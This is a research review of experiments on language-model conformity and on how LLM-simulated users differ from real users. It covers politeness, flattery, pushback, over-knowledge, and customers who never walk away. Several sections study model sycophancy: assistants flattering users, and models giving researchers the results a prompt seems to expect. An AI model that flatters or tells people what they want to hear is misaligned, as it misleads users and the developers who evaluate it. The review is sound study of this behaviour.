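| The same six lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Named people speaking conversationally | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models abandoned two thirds of their correct answers even when the lines were not attributed to any speaker. Attributing the lines to numbered persons made them slightly less persuasive. Only attributing them to an expert panel clearly increased that share, by 12.9 points, but expertise is a reason to think that an answer is right.

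Hu and Qu ruled out several trivial explanations. The effect was about as large when each line used different wording, so exact repetition isn't necessary. It nearly vanished when the lines named an option that didn't exist, such as E when the choices ran from A to D. The effect also corrected errors, since models that had been wrong switched to the repeated answer 63.1% of the time when it was correct.

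Hu and Qu's other controls make it less likely that this effect is entirely sycophancy towards the researcher. A prompt always has a writer, and a model that has learned to trust its user might read "The answer is B" as the user's own opinion. But the models gave up 67.7% of their correct answers even when the wrong answer appeared in what the prompt presented as a corrupted log file, which a model is unlikely to take as the user's opinion.

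Most of the conformity among Asch's students disappeared when they could answer in writing instead of aloud, but in the models Hu and Qu tested, most of the effect remained even with no other people in the prompt.

The experiment also shows how much a conformity rate depends on the prompt's layout. Three of Hu and Qu's six models also appear in Soffer and colleagues' study, and the two studies share several sources of questions. None of those three models averaged more than 16.9% in Soffer and colleagues' study, while Hu and Qu's six models averaged 57.4% with the numbered persons. Hu and Qu showed the model its own first answer and then pushed the wrong answer it was most likely to give, whereas Soffer and colleagues started afresh and listed only answer letters. These details seem to matter more than whether the prompt includes people. However, Hu and Qu tested only small models, and the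 speaker may matter more in larger ones.

### Being watched

The speaker-free control concerns where an answer comes from, but normative influence depends on who will see the reply and what they might do about it.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, varied this. They placed a model in a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred, say, the apple, and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the banana. Neither fruit is correct, so the colleagues' preference is little evidence about which to choose. The researchers then changed one sentence at a time and recorded 120 votes for each version.

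Four of the six models gave way to their colleagues more often on a named ballot than on a secret one. Llama 3.1 70B always voted with its colleagues on the named ballot. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but gave way much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of the changes. To test informational influence, the researchers told the models that the colleagues had seen the room and noted the colour of its walls. Five of the six models then gave way more often.

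Bellina and colleagues found something similar in image tasks that have a right answer. Most of their models conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see the reply. They used 100 wordings of that sentence, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

These findings are compatible with Hu and Qu's, because models can be indifferent to who asserts something and still react to being told that others are watching. A line that begins "Person 3" names a source but doesn't mention an audience, and Hu and Qu never told their models that anyone would see the reply.

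It's less clear how well the reaction matches people's, because Bito and colleagues had no human participants. A preference for apples stated only in one line of a prompt is also easy to give up, and many people would go along with colleagues who wanted bananas. A sentence about performance reviews may also signal to the model which result the researcher expects.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, raise a more basic problem. Asch's students sat among people who could think badly of them, whereas scripted participants can't approve or disapprove of anything. Anagnou and Salge call the models' conformity an "emulated regularity", a pattern that social approval and disapproval once maintained among people and that the model has picked up from their writing. A model can still serve as a simulated user without the human motive, because it only has to respond as the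 person would. But it is risky to predict a model's behaviour from human motives. A real employee, for example, cares more about her boss's review than a stranger's opinion, and only measurement can show whether a model has picked up the size of that difference.

### Being unsure

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how models weigh other people's judgements against their own evidence. Nine models played a doctor, a lawyer and an investment analyst. In each case, the model received one clue of its own and the verdicts of one to three advisers, and was told how accurate each was. The clue and each adviser were equally accurate, at 66.7% in the medical task, 55% in the legal task and 70% in the investment task.

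There is a correct way to combine such evidence. A source that is right with probability *q* contributes

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

to the case for its answer, and the contributions add up. Zhong and colleagues estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 means taking it at exactly its stated accuracy. In the legal task, where everyone was barely better than chance, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. In the medical task, the weights were 0.57 and 0.66, and in the investment task 0.85 and 0.71. When their own clue and the advisers' verdicts cancelled each other out, the models sided with their own clue 40% of the time in the legal task, compared with 54% in the medical and 61% in the investment task.

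The researchers conclude that high uncertainty adds something resembling normative influence. Much of the pattern could also arise without any wish for approval, if the models treated all the advisers as moderately reliable and adjusted too little for the prompt's descriptions of them. A weight of 1.55 on an adviser who is right 55% of the time amounts to treating that adviser as 58% accurate. By the same conversion, the models treated the medical advisers as 61% accurate instead of 66.7%, and the investment advisers as 65% accurate instead of 70%. This explanation doesn't account for why the models adjusted more for their own clues, which they treated as 54%, 60% and 67% accurate. The three tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, so uncertainty may not be the only cause.

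### Whether this is sycophancy

The little evidence available suggests that post-training reduces conformity to a group, whereas it should increase conformity if simulated users conform because assistants learn to please. Anagnou and Salge describe an Asch-type study by Zhu and colleagues in which instruction tuning reduced conformity, sharply in two model families and slightly in two others. Yang and colleagues similarly found that instruction tuning made models less likely to drop a correct answer under pushback.

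Soffer and colleagues also argue that training a model to please its user doesn't explain why it would agree with a third party, let alone why their models agreed less with strangers from "Group Green" than with unlabelled strangers. They suspect that models learned both habits from human text, which is full of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

So a persona that gives in to its friends in a story is not necessarily showing an assistant's eagerness to please. Sycophancy is a more plausible explanation in the named version of the Asch test, because the model gives the researcher the result that the prompt seems to suggest. Some of Asch's student subjects also went along so as not to spoil his results.

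### When the model plays a person

An early attempt to simulate social pressure on particular people tested obedience to authority. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of 40 (65%) continued to the end. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used a version of GPT-3 to write the actions of 100 participants, each with a title and surname such as "Ms. Wagner", and 75 continued to the end. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Because the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, the researchers also invented a scenario in which participants are ordered to plunge a sleepy driver into water. Again 75 of 100 obeyed, but there is no human result to compare this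 with.

There is little evidence on how personas behave in the Asch test itself. Soffer and colleagues deliberately avoided role-play. Bellina and colleagues assigned nationalities to models and found that the models followed compatriots more than foreigners, but didn't compare them with people from those countries. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) puts models in the place of real discussion groups and finds that they overstate how much the people agreed.

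Bose's two personas come closest to a direct test. In the named line test, the agreeable persona raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2%, and the disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models. Franzen and Mader found no link between agreeableness and conformity in people, so a one-sentence description of a trait seems to affect a model much more than the trait itself affects a person.

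A sentence about valuing group harmony comes close to an instruction to go along with the group. The models may just have followed it, and Bose doesn't claim to have simulated agreeable people. But ordinary personas contain such sentences too. A company that describes a typical customer as "easy-going and open to advice" may have decided how she will respond to a salesman before the conversation starts.

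A strong persona can also hide the effect of the pressure. In another of Bose's experiments, a fictional colleague asked the model for a costly favour, sometimes after doing it a favour first. People usually feel some obligation to return a favour, but here the earlier favour made no difference. The agreeable persona said yes every time and the disagreeable one almost never did.

Bose's published results give the agreeable persona's conformity only for the named test. They omit its conformity when the test is not named, which would be the most useful number for judging simulated users, because a simulated user in a survey or product trial would normally face social pressure without being told that the study is about conformity.

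## Simulated and real users in conversation with an assistant

In a chat with an AI assistant, social pressure is mild and unstated. The assistant agrees, flatters and makes suggestions, and the user can go along or not. Transcripts show what users did, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. If simulated users are more accommodating than people in these chats, human misreporting cannot be the reason.

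### The same chats with people and with GPT-4o

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each participant completed four rounds of conversation: one on any topic, one on something important to them, one on something controversial in their community, and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from four anonymous models, talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked them. The models were all versions of Meta's Llama: a standard model, one with a description of the participant in its prompt, and two that the researchers had trained further on the earlier ratings.

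The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, playing each participant. Each persona contained the person's demographics, their description of their values, and a short statement they wrote about how an AI should behave. GPT-4o received the same topic instruction as the person, talked with the four models for the same number of turns, and ranked them.

GPT-4o's prompt included an instruction to reflect its "personal traits/preferences", with an example of a user who mentions his taste in music and then asks for a film recommendation. Some of the simulated users' extra talk about themselves may therefore come from the instructions. The prompt contained no instruction to be agreeable.

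### How agreeable the users were

Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the users in each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, using a written description of each score. Sycophancy meant excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement and attempts to get its approval. Relationship-seeking meant treating the assistant as a social equal, for example by asking for its opinions. Self-disclosure meant volunteering more about oneself than the question required.

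| Average score (1 to 10) | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

About 90% of the human conversations got the lowest possible sycophancy score. The other 10% must have averaged about 2.8 to bring the overall average to 1.18, so even the people who showed some sycophancy usually showed less than the average simulated user.

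Simulated and real users all scored 1 in the opening message, because there was nothing yet to agree with. Simulated users' scores rose sharply after the assistant's first reply and kept rising, while real users' scores rose only slightly.

The way people talk to assistants outside experiments makes their low scores plausible. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations, again using a model as judge. The model labelled users' tone blunt in 81.5% of the conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%.

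The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score a sample of 50 conversations for sycophancy three times, and the scores were almost identical each time. The scorer is therefore consistent, but human readers might not agree with it. Topics also differed. Simulated users favoured familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real users also brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration. An assistant's answer about remote work is easier to applaud, so the choice of topic could account for part of the gap. It probably doesn't account for most of it, since simulated users scored higher in all four rounds, including the one on emotional wellbeing.

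### How users responded to a flattering assistant

High average sycophancy is a matter of level. To measure sensitivity, Kirk and colleagues scored each message separately and checked whether users became more sycophantic after the assistant had been sycophantic. They used conversations with at least three user messages, and only those with the two further-trained models, which left about 6,800 observations each for people and simulated users. Leaving out adjustments for the individual participant and the model, they estimated

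user's score = constant + *b* × assistant's previous score + *c* × user's own previous score.

The last term accounts for the tendency of a user who gushes in one message to gush in the next, whatever the assistant does. The coefficient of interest is *b*, the change in the user's score for each extra point in the assistant's. The researchers used a second equation to estimate the effect of the user's message on the assistant's reply. They repeated the analysis for relationship-seeking.

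| Change in score per extra point | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's sycophancy → user's next message | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| User's sycophancy → assistant's reply | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Assistant's relationship-seeking → user's next message | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| User's relationship-seeking → assistant's reply | 0.139 | −0.084 |

If the assistant's reply scores 5 for sycophancy instead of 1, the user's next message scores about 0.23 points higher, whether the user is a person or GPT-4o. The simulated users resemble Simulator A in the petition example, which signed far too often but reacted to the friends' signatures just as people did. They praise the assistant far more than people do, but their praise depends little on how it behaves. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* also interprets the experiment as showing similar slopes for participants and their simulated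 twins.

The simulated users responded less than people did to relationship-seeking by the assistant. When the assistant became friendlier, people became slightly friendlier too, while the simulated users showed no reliable reaction. The simulated users' friendliness depended mostly on how friendly they had already been.

The experiment supports the claim that simulated users are too agreeable, but not the claim that they overstate responsiveness. The 95% interval for the difference between simulated users and people in their reaction to sycophancy runs from −0.04 to +0.02, so simulated users are unlikely to react much more strongly than people do.

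The comparison may even overstate how sensitive simulated users are relative to real ones. Most messages from real users scored 1, the bottom of the scale, where small changes in warmth don't register. With finer scoring, real users' response might be larger than 0.057. Simulated users' scores also varied almost twice as much from message to message, so a response of 0.057 is only about half as large relative to that variation as it is for real users.

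However, the researchers didn't randomly vary how sycophantic each reply was, so something else in the conversation, such as a cheerful topic, could have raised both the assistant's score and the user's. Participants talked to four models, two of which were about half a point more sycophantic than the others. Participants' own sycophancy did not differ reliably between models, but with an effect of 0.057 per point, half a point would change the user's score by only about 0.03, too little to notice.

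Flattery is also an unusual kind of pressure, because a user can warm to a flattering assistant without giving up an opinion. Reactions to flattery are therefore weak evidence of how users respond when the assistant, or anyone else, disagrees with them. In some tests of disagreement, simulated users even object more often than people do.

### How the assistant responded to its users

In the turn-by-turn analysis, the clearest difference was that the assistant's replies were more sycophantic after a more sycophantic message from a person, but less sycophantic after one from a simulated user.

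Kirk and colleagues don't establish why the reversal occurred. The amount of praise may matter. People's occasional sycophancy was mild, while a simulated user's message perhaps contained little except praise, which left the assistant nothing to agree with. Despite the reversal, the assistants scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy overall with simulated users than with people.

A developer who relied on these simulated users would therefore overestimate how sycophantic the assistant is with real customers, and would miss that customers' own sycophancy makes the assistant more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues correctly call the human pattern mutually reinforcing, but the effect is small. An extra point of sycophancy in a person's message raises the assistant's reply by 0.151 points, which raises the person's next message by 0.151 × 0.057, or less than a hundredth of a point.

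### Whether flattery won users over

Participants' rankings of the four models give another measure of responsiveness. Among people, each extra point of sycophancy raised the odds that a model ranked first by 18%, after adjustment for its other traits and the length of its answers. Kirk and colleagues report that simulated users shared this preference equally. But in the same analysis, the effect on the odds was 1.12 times as large for simulated users, a difference that is just statistically significant and disappears without the adjustment for length. Simulated users were therefore at most slightly more responsive to sycophancy than people were, and they valued relationship-seeking less.

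The simulated users' combined rankings put the four models in the same order as people's, but individual simulated users matched particular people poorly. A simulated user picked the same favourite as the person it was playing only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The order of the models in the prompt also strongly influenced the simulated users. They chose the first model 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people only slightly preferred the last position.

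### Customers who need something done

*PRISM-X* used only one, old simulator, but two studies of customer service suggest that at least the excess politeness is not limited to that experiment. Both used τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent helps customers change flights or return purchases. A language model normally plays the customer, but these studies also recruited people to play the same customers.

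*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. People also used more accusatory language. GPT-4o proposed a change of plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

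Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores for how closely simulated users match people. Four cover conversational habits, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers how users rate the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. More capable models did not reliably match people more closely.

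The index doesn't show whether a simulator is too compliant or too stubborn. For each habit, it compares the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H* using

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

When GPT-4o simulates users, 49.0% of its messages are polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and it scores about 48 points. A simulator with under 5% polite messages would get the same score.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They removed personality descriptions from the instructions, so neither the people nor GPT-4o had a cue to be polite. Politeness markers appeared in 39.2% of the simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. The simulated users also asked questions about twice as often (18.8% of messages compared with 9.8%).

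Cultural differences can't explain the politeness gap. When Seshadri and colleagues divided participants by country, and the Americans also by age and dialect, the groups' politeness rates ranged from 15.6% to 24.0%, all far below GPT-4o's. The study by Zhou and colleagues isn't fully independent of this one, since the two share a test and a simulator, but Zhou and colleagues also found a similar excess in a newer model. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was polite in 44% of its messages, while people were polite in 11% of theirs.

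### Politeness and giving way

Counting polite words measures how users talk but not whether they yield. A customer who says "No, thank you, I'd like the full refund, please" uses two polite phrases without conceding anything.

*TRACER* (2026) examined why simulated users' conversations seemed non-human. Among the standard simulators, excessive cooperativeness was a reason in 81 to 86% of cases, but excessive politeness in only 0.4 to 14%. Simulated users might thus be too cooperative without sounding unusually polite, and a prompt that removes the pleasantries may leave them too cooperative.

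In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the simulated customer comes closer to yielding. The customer wants to change a booking for a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent finds the wrong reservation. The person who played this customer replied "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but meanwhile told the agent to add three bags to a different one. Zhou and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Neither do their counts, which cover all of a customer's messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent.

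Zhou and colleagues also report that the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% with some. They conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". That seems right, but a task can be easy because the customer gives way or because she explains clearly what she wants. Simulators tend to give their details at the start, whereas people reveal them gradually. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds that two recent models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still reveal much more of their request in the first message than real users do.

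Seshadri and colleagues' review of 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users also suggests that clarity matters. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. A simulator that avoids such errors makes the agent look better, even if it never gives in to the agent.

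The human participants in these two studies were paid to play a part. They may have been more patient than customers whose own money is at stake, and so may understate how much real customers resist. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that real users were often confrontational when a service failed, while simulated users hedged and took care to save face.

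### What prompting changed

If excess politeness were only a default tone, a better prompt should remove it. Zhou and colleagues tried such a prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
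| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages proposing a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt removed about half of the excess politeness, but GPT-5-mini became too uncertain. It also expressed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Overall, it became less like people. The table also shows that not all simulators change plans often. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini proposed changes less often than people did, while GPT-4o proposed them more often.

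Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate with simulated users fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, close to the 45.2% it had achieved with Americans. They also measured the gap between success rates with simulated users and with people across six levels of task difficulty. This gap shrank by 4.9 percentage points for Black Americans who spoke African American English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans. It grew by 2.4 points for white Americans who spoke standard English and by 1.0 for Nigerians. With only 18 tasks, some of these shifts could be due to chance. They have no obvious link to how polite each group was, since Nigerians and white Americans used slightly fewer polite words than Indians and Kenyans.

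*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automated the search for better instructions. A program generated personas, ran the conversations, compared them with real ones on 19 measurable habits, and revised itself over as many as 70 rounds. Simply asking a model to write varied personas had achieved little. With the personas from the search, the spread of simulated users' habits overlapped with real users' by 79% on average, compared with 56% for the standard simulator. The search produced concrete instructions, such as to answer only one question at a time or to leave the order number out of the opening message. In a blind test, human judges judged 80.4% of these simulated users to be human, compared with 80.0% of real users and 46.5% of the standard simulator's users.

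The closer match comes partly from the method, because the search rewarded personas for resembling people on the same 19 habits. Still, the improvement seems to extend beyond those habits. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas, then tested both with 36 people in 239 chats. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, against 29.5% for the other, and took fewer actions that the customer didn't want.

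Other researchers have tried to change the simulator's internal workings directly. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two as a "user direction", which they could strengthen while the model was writing. This direction pointed only modestly away from traits such as accommodating and cooperative. That fits the idea that a model trained as an assistant keeps some of its habits when it plays someone else.

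Strengthening the direction made the model's messages shorter and more casual, but it also exaggerated some user behaviors. In a tutoring test, real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, compared with 39.4% for the unmodified model and 57.2% for the most strongly modified version. The model's rate of mistakes also rose from 12.7% to 24.7%, while real students' was 9.7%. Strong modification also weakened the traits that the prompt had assigned to individual students, so the simulated users sounded more generic.

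## Users who object and customers who leave

Polite words and praise are weak evidence of what a user does when an assistant contradicts him or when he has had enough of a salesman. Two studies tested this by stopping real conversations partway and comparing the person's next message with the one a simulator wrote at the same point. Simulated users objected more than real ones in the first study, and simulated customers refused less than real ones in the second.

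### When the assistant disagrees

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to find replies in which the assistant took a clear position on a user's claim. The assistant challenged the claim in 868 conversations and endorsed it in 953. A simulator then read each conversation through the assistant's reply and wrote the user's next message, or declined to reply.

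Another model labelled each next message without being told whether a person or a simulator had written it. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position. The main results cover the 1,777 conversations in which both the person and the main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, replied.

People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang summarises the difference as the stance gap, *D*:

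*D* = (simulator after challenge − simulator after endorsement) − (people after challenge − people after endorsement)

For Luna, *D* is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to −8. A negative *D* means the simulator's objections depend less on the assistant's stance than people's do. A simulator that objects too often by the same amount in both situations has a *D* of zero, so *D* measures sensitivity to the assistant's stance separately from the overall rate of objection.

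Huang also tested four other simulators, the three Claude models on only 200 conversations.

| Simulator | People: challenged / endorsed | Simulator: challenged / endorsed | *D* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% / 8.2% | 27.1% / 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% / 7.9% | 33.8% / 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% / 9.4% | 50.0% / 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 43.4% / 23.6% | +8 |
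| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 13.5% / 7.1% | −5 |

Sonnet and Opus came close to human sensitivity but objected two to three and a half times as often as people. Haiku was the only simulator that objected less often than people. The Claude models' values of *D* are rough because there were fewer than 100 conversations of each kind, but Sonnet and Opus were clearly more sensitive than Luna on the same conversations.

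Luna did respond to challenges in one way that the pushback rate misses. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of people's. After an endorsement, the rates were 3.5% and 2.8%. Claude read 40 of Luna's "I meant" messages for Huang and found that 19 merely insisted on the request in other words. At least 12 of those met the study's definition of pushback. If a share *f* of all such messages is really pushback, then

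*D* = 14.8 × *f* − 12.2.

If *f* is between 0.3 (12 of the 40) and 0.5 (roughly 19 of the 40), *D* is between about −8 and −5, so disguised insistence accounts for a third to three fifths of the gap. It would account for the whole gap only if more than 80% of the messages were pushback.

### Objecting to errors

Huang had a model judge whether the assistant's position was correct, which shows what Luna was reacting to.

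| Assistant's reply | Pushback from people | Pushback from Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

People objected about 12 percentage points more often when the assistant disagreed with them, whether or not it was right. An error by the assistant added only about 5 points. For Luna, an error added 28 points after a challenge and 42 after an endorsement.

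In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated his argument. Luna, writing as the same user, instead rejected his claim, objecting that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system and that the argument therefore failed. Claude checked 20 such conversations. Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10 of them, and the real users did so in none.

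The two rates are identical at 27.1% partly because of how often the assistant was right in this sample. When the assistant was right, Luna objected to challenges 5 points more often than to endorsements, as a person might, though by a smaller margin. When the assistant was wrong, Luna objected to challenges 9 points less often than to endorsements. *D* therefore depends on the conversations sampled as well as on the simulator. It would be about −7 if the assistant were always right and about −21 if it were always wrong.

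Sycophancy towards the assistant explains all of this poorly. A sycophantic simulated user would accept corrections and welcome agreement, but Luna disputed agreement more than half the time when the shared belief was false. Luna may still be behaving like an assistant, since developers also train assistants to correct mistakes.

### Simulated people who know too much

Huang compares Luna's behaviour to the "curse of knowledge", economists' term for the difficulty of ignoring what you know when predicting the behaviour of someone who doesn't know it. Other simulations show the problem more directly. When Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, most of the ones played by newer GPT models gave the exact melting point of aluminium. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that digital twins tended to display perfect knowledge where the people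 they represented did not.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren on reading tests. The children answered 69% of the questions correctly. Six models, each told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes, scored between 96% and 98.5%. Telling a model to play a below-average pupil did not work reliably.

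Restricting the model's access to the text worked better. The researchers had the model note at most four facts from the text, then took the text away before asking the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this reduced the gap between its score and the children's average from 28.5 points to 3.1. But the model still tended to miss different questions than the children did. The correlation between its success on each question and the children's was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real children.

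Excess knowledge also affects what simulated users ask. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, had eight models write search queries for people who had not yet searched. One was worried about a friend's health after a trip to Britain during the mad cow outbreak. A person might search for the symptoms of mad cow disease in humans, but a model's query mentioned prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results. Across 77,004 queries, about 7% of the specific concepts looked like such leaks, although human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of those they examined. Prompts reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them, while filtering the finished queries removed 99%.

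### Two attempts to fix the simulator

Huang first showed Luna what three real users had said in similar conversations where the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's overall rate of pushback fell to about 24%, closer to the human rate, but it still objected equally often to challenges and endorsements. Showing it three randomly chosen examples worked about as well. Luna seems to have learned from the examples how users write, but not when they object.

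The second fix instructed Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, this raised *D* by 11 points and brought Luna's sensitivity to stance up to the human level. Nearly all of the improvement came from endorsements of false claims, after which Luna's pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. Pushback hardly changed after challenges that the judge considered wrong (53.7% to 52.0%). Luna therefore refuted its own persona less often but corrected the assistant about as often as before.

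This is weak evidence that excess knowledge caused the original problem. The new prompt named the cue that Huang was measuring, so Luna may simply have followed the instruction. A simulator that objects more to disagreement because the prompt mentions it might fail on kinds of pressure the prompt doesn't mention.

### How firm the stance gap is

Users were not randomly assigned to be challenged by the assistant. Huang also used different search methods to find challenges and endorsements, so the two sets differ in topic and period. In the largest batch collected by a single method, *D* shrank to −8, with an interval that just reaches zero. The challenges were also unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 ordinary challenges, only 8 to 10% of users pushed back.

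Another weakness is that models supplied all the labels. The main judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same family as Luna. On subsets of 100 conversations, labels from Claude Opus also gave a negative *D*, but labels from Claude Sonnet, which judged without extended reasoning, gave +2. The main judge detected only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set, so real and simulated users may both object more often than the figures suggest.

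The correctness labels also depend on the judge. When Opus relabelled 150 challenges, people, like Luna, objected more often when the assistant was wrong (26.6%) than when it was right (13.8%). Luna's rates were 49.5% and 25.4%. By these labels, an error by the assistant raises Luna's objection rate about twice as much as people's, compared with about six times as much by the original labels.

A user who dislikes being contradicted can leave without replying. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna declined to reply more often after an endorsement. In a random sample of 300 conversations that included those who left, *D* was −17.

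### When the customer loses interest

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) focuses on customers who leave. In earlier tests of simulated customers, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, researchers paid participants to pursue an assigned goal, so someone told to change a flight couldn't decide that he didn't want to. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and 793 of them eventually paid.

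Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points, after about 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages. If the parent had paid, he first cut the conversation off at the payment. At each stopping point, a Claude model received the conversation so far and a profile of the family, then wrote the parent's next message. A judge model rated the willingness shown in the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The simulator's error is the simulated message's score minus the real message's score.

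The simulator overstated parents' willingness by an average of 0.40 steps among those who never bought, but by only 0.09 steps among those who did.

| | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator kept customers talking after their real counterparts had lost interest. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulator did not invent purchases, and the share of non-buyers' messages at the "deciding" step was 4.3% in both the real and simulated conversations.

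Chen's main result is a 0.30-step difference between the simulator's errors for non-buyers and for buyers. The difference was about as large when a DeepSeek model played the parents (0.33) and when one did the judging (0.35). It grew over the conversation, from 0.05 at the first point to 0.15 at the second and 0.71 at the third, when the simulator was half a step too willing for non-buyers and 0.20 steps too reluctant for buyers. Earlier, it had been 0.20 to 0.28 steps too willing for buyers, so its average error for them is small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

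### What the simulator had no way of knowing

Chen also told the simulator that parents may be uninterested, brief or impatient and need not feign interest. The simulator's average error over all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04 steps, but it was now 0.19 steps too reluctant for buyers and still 0.10 steps too willing for non-buyers. The gap between the two groups' errors, now 0.29 steps, had barely changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which parents should be uninterested, and that better prompting won't solve the problem.

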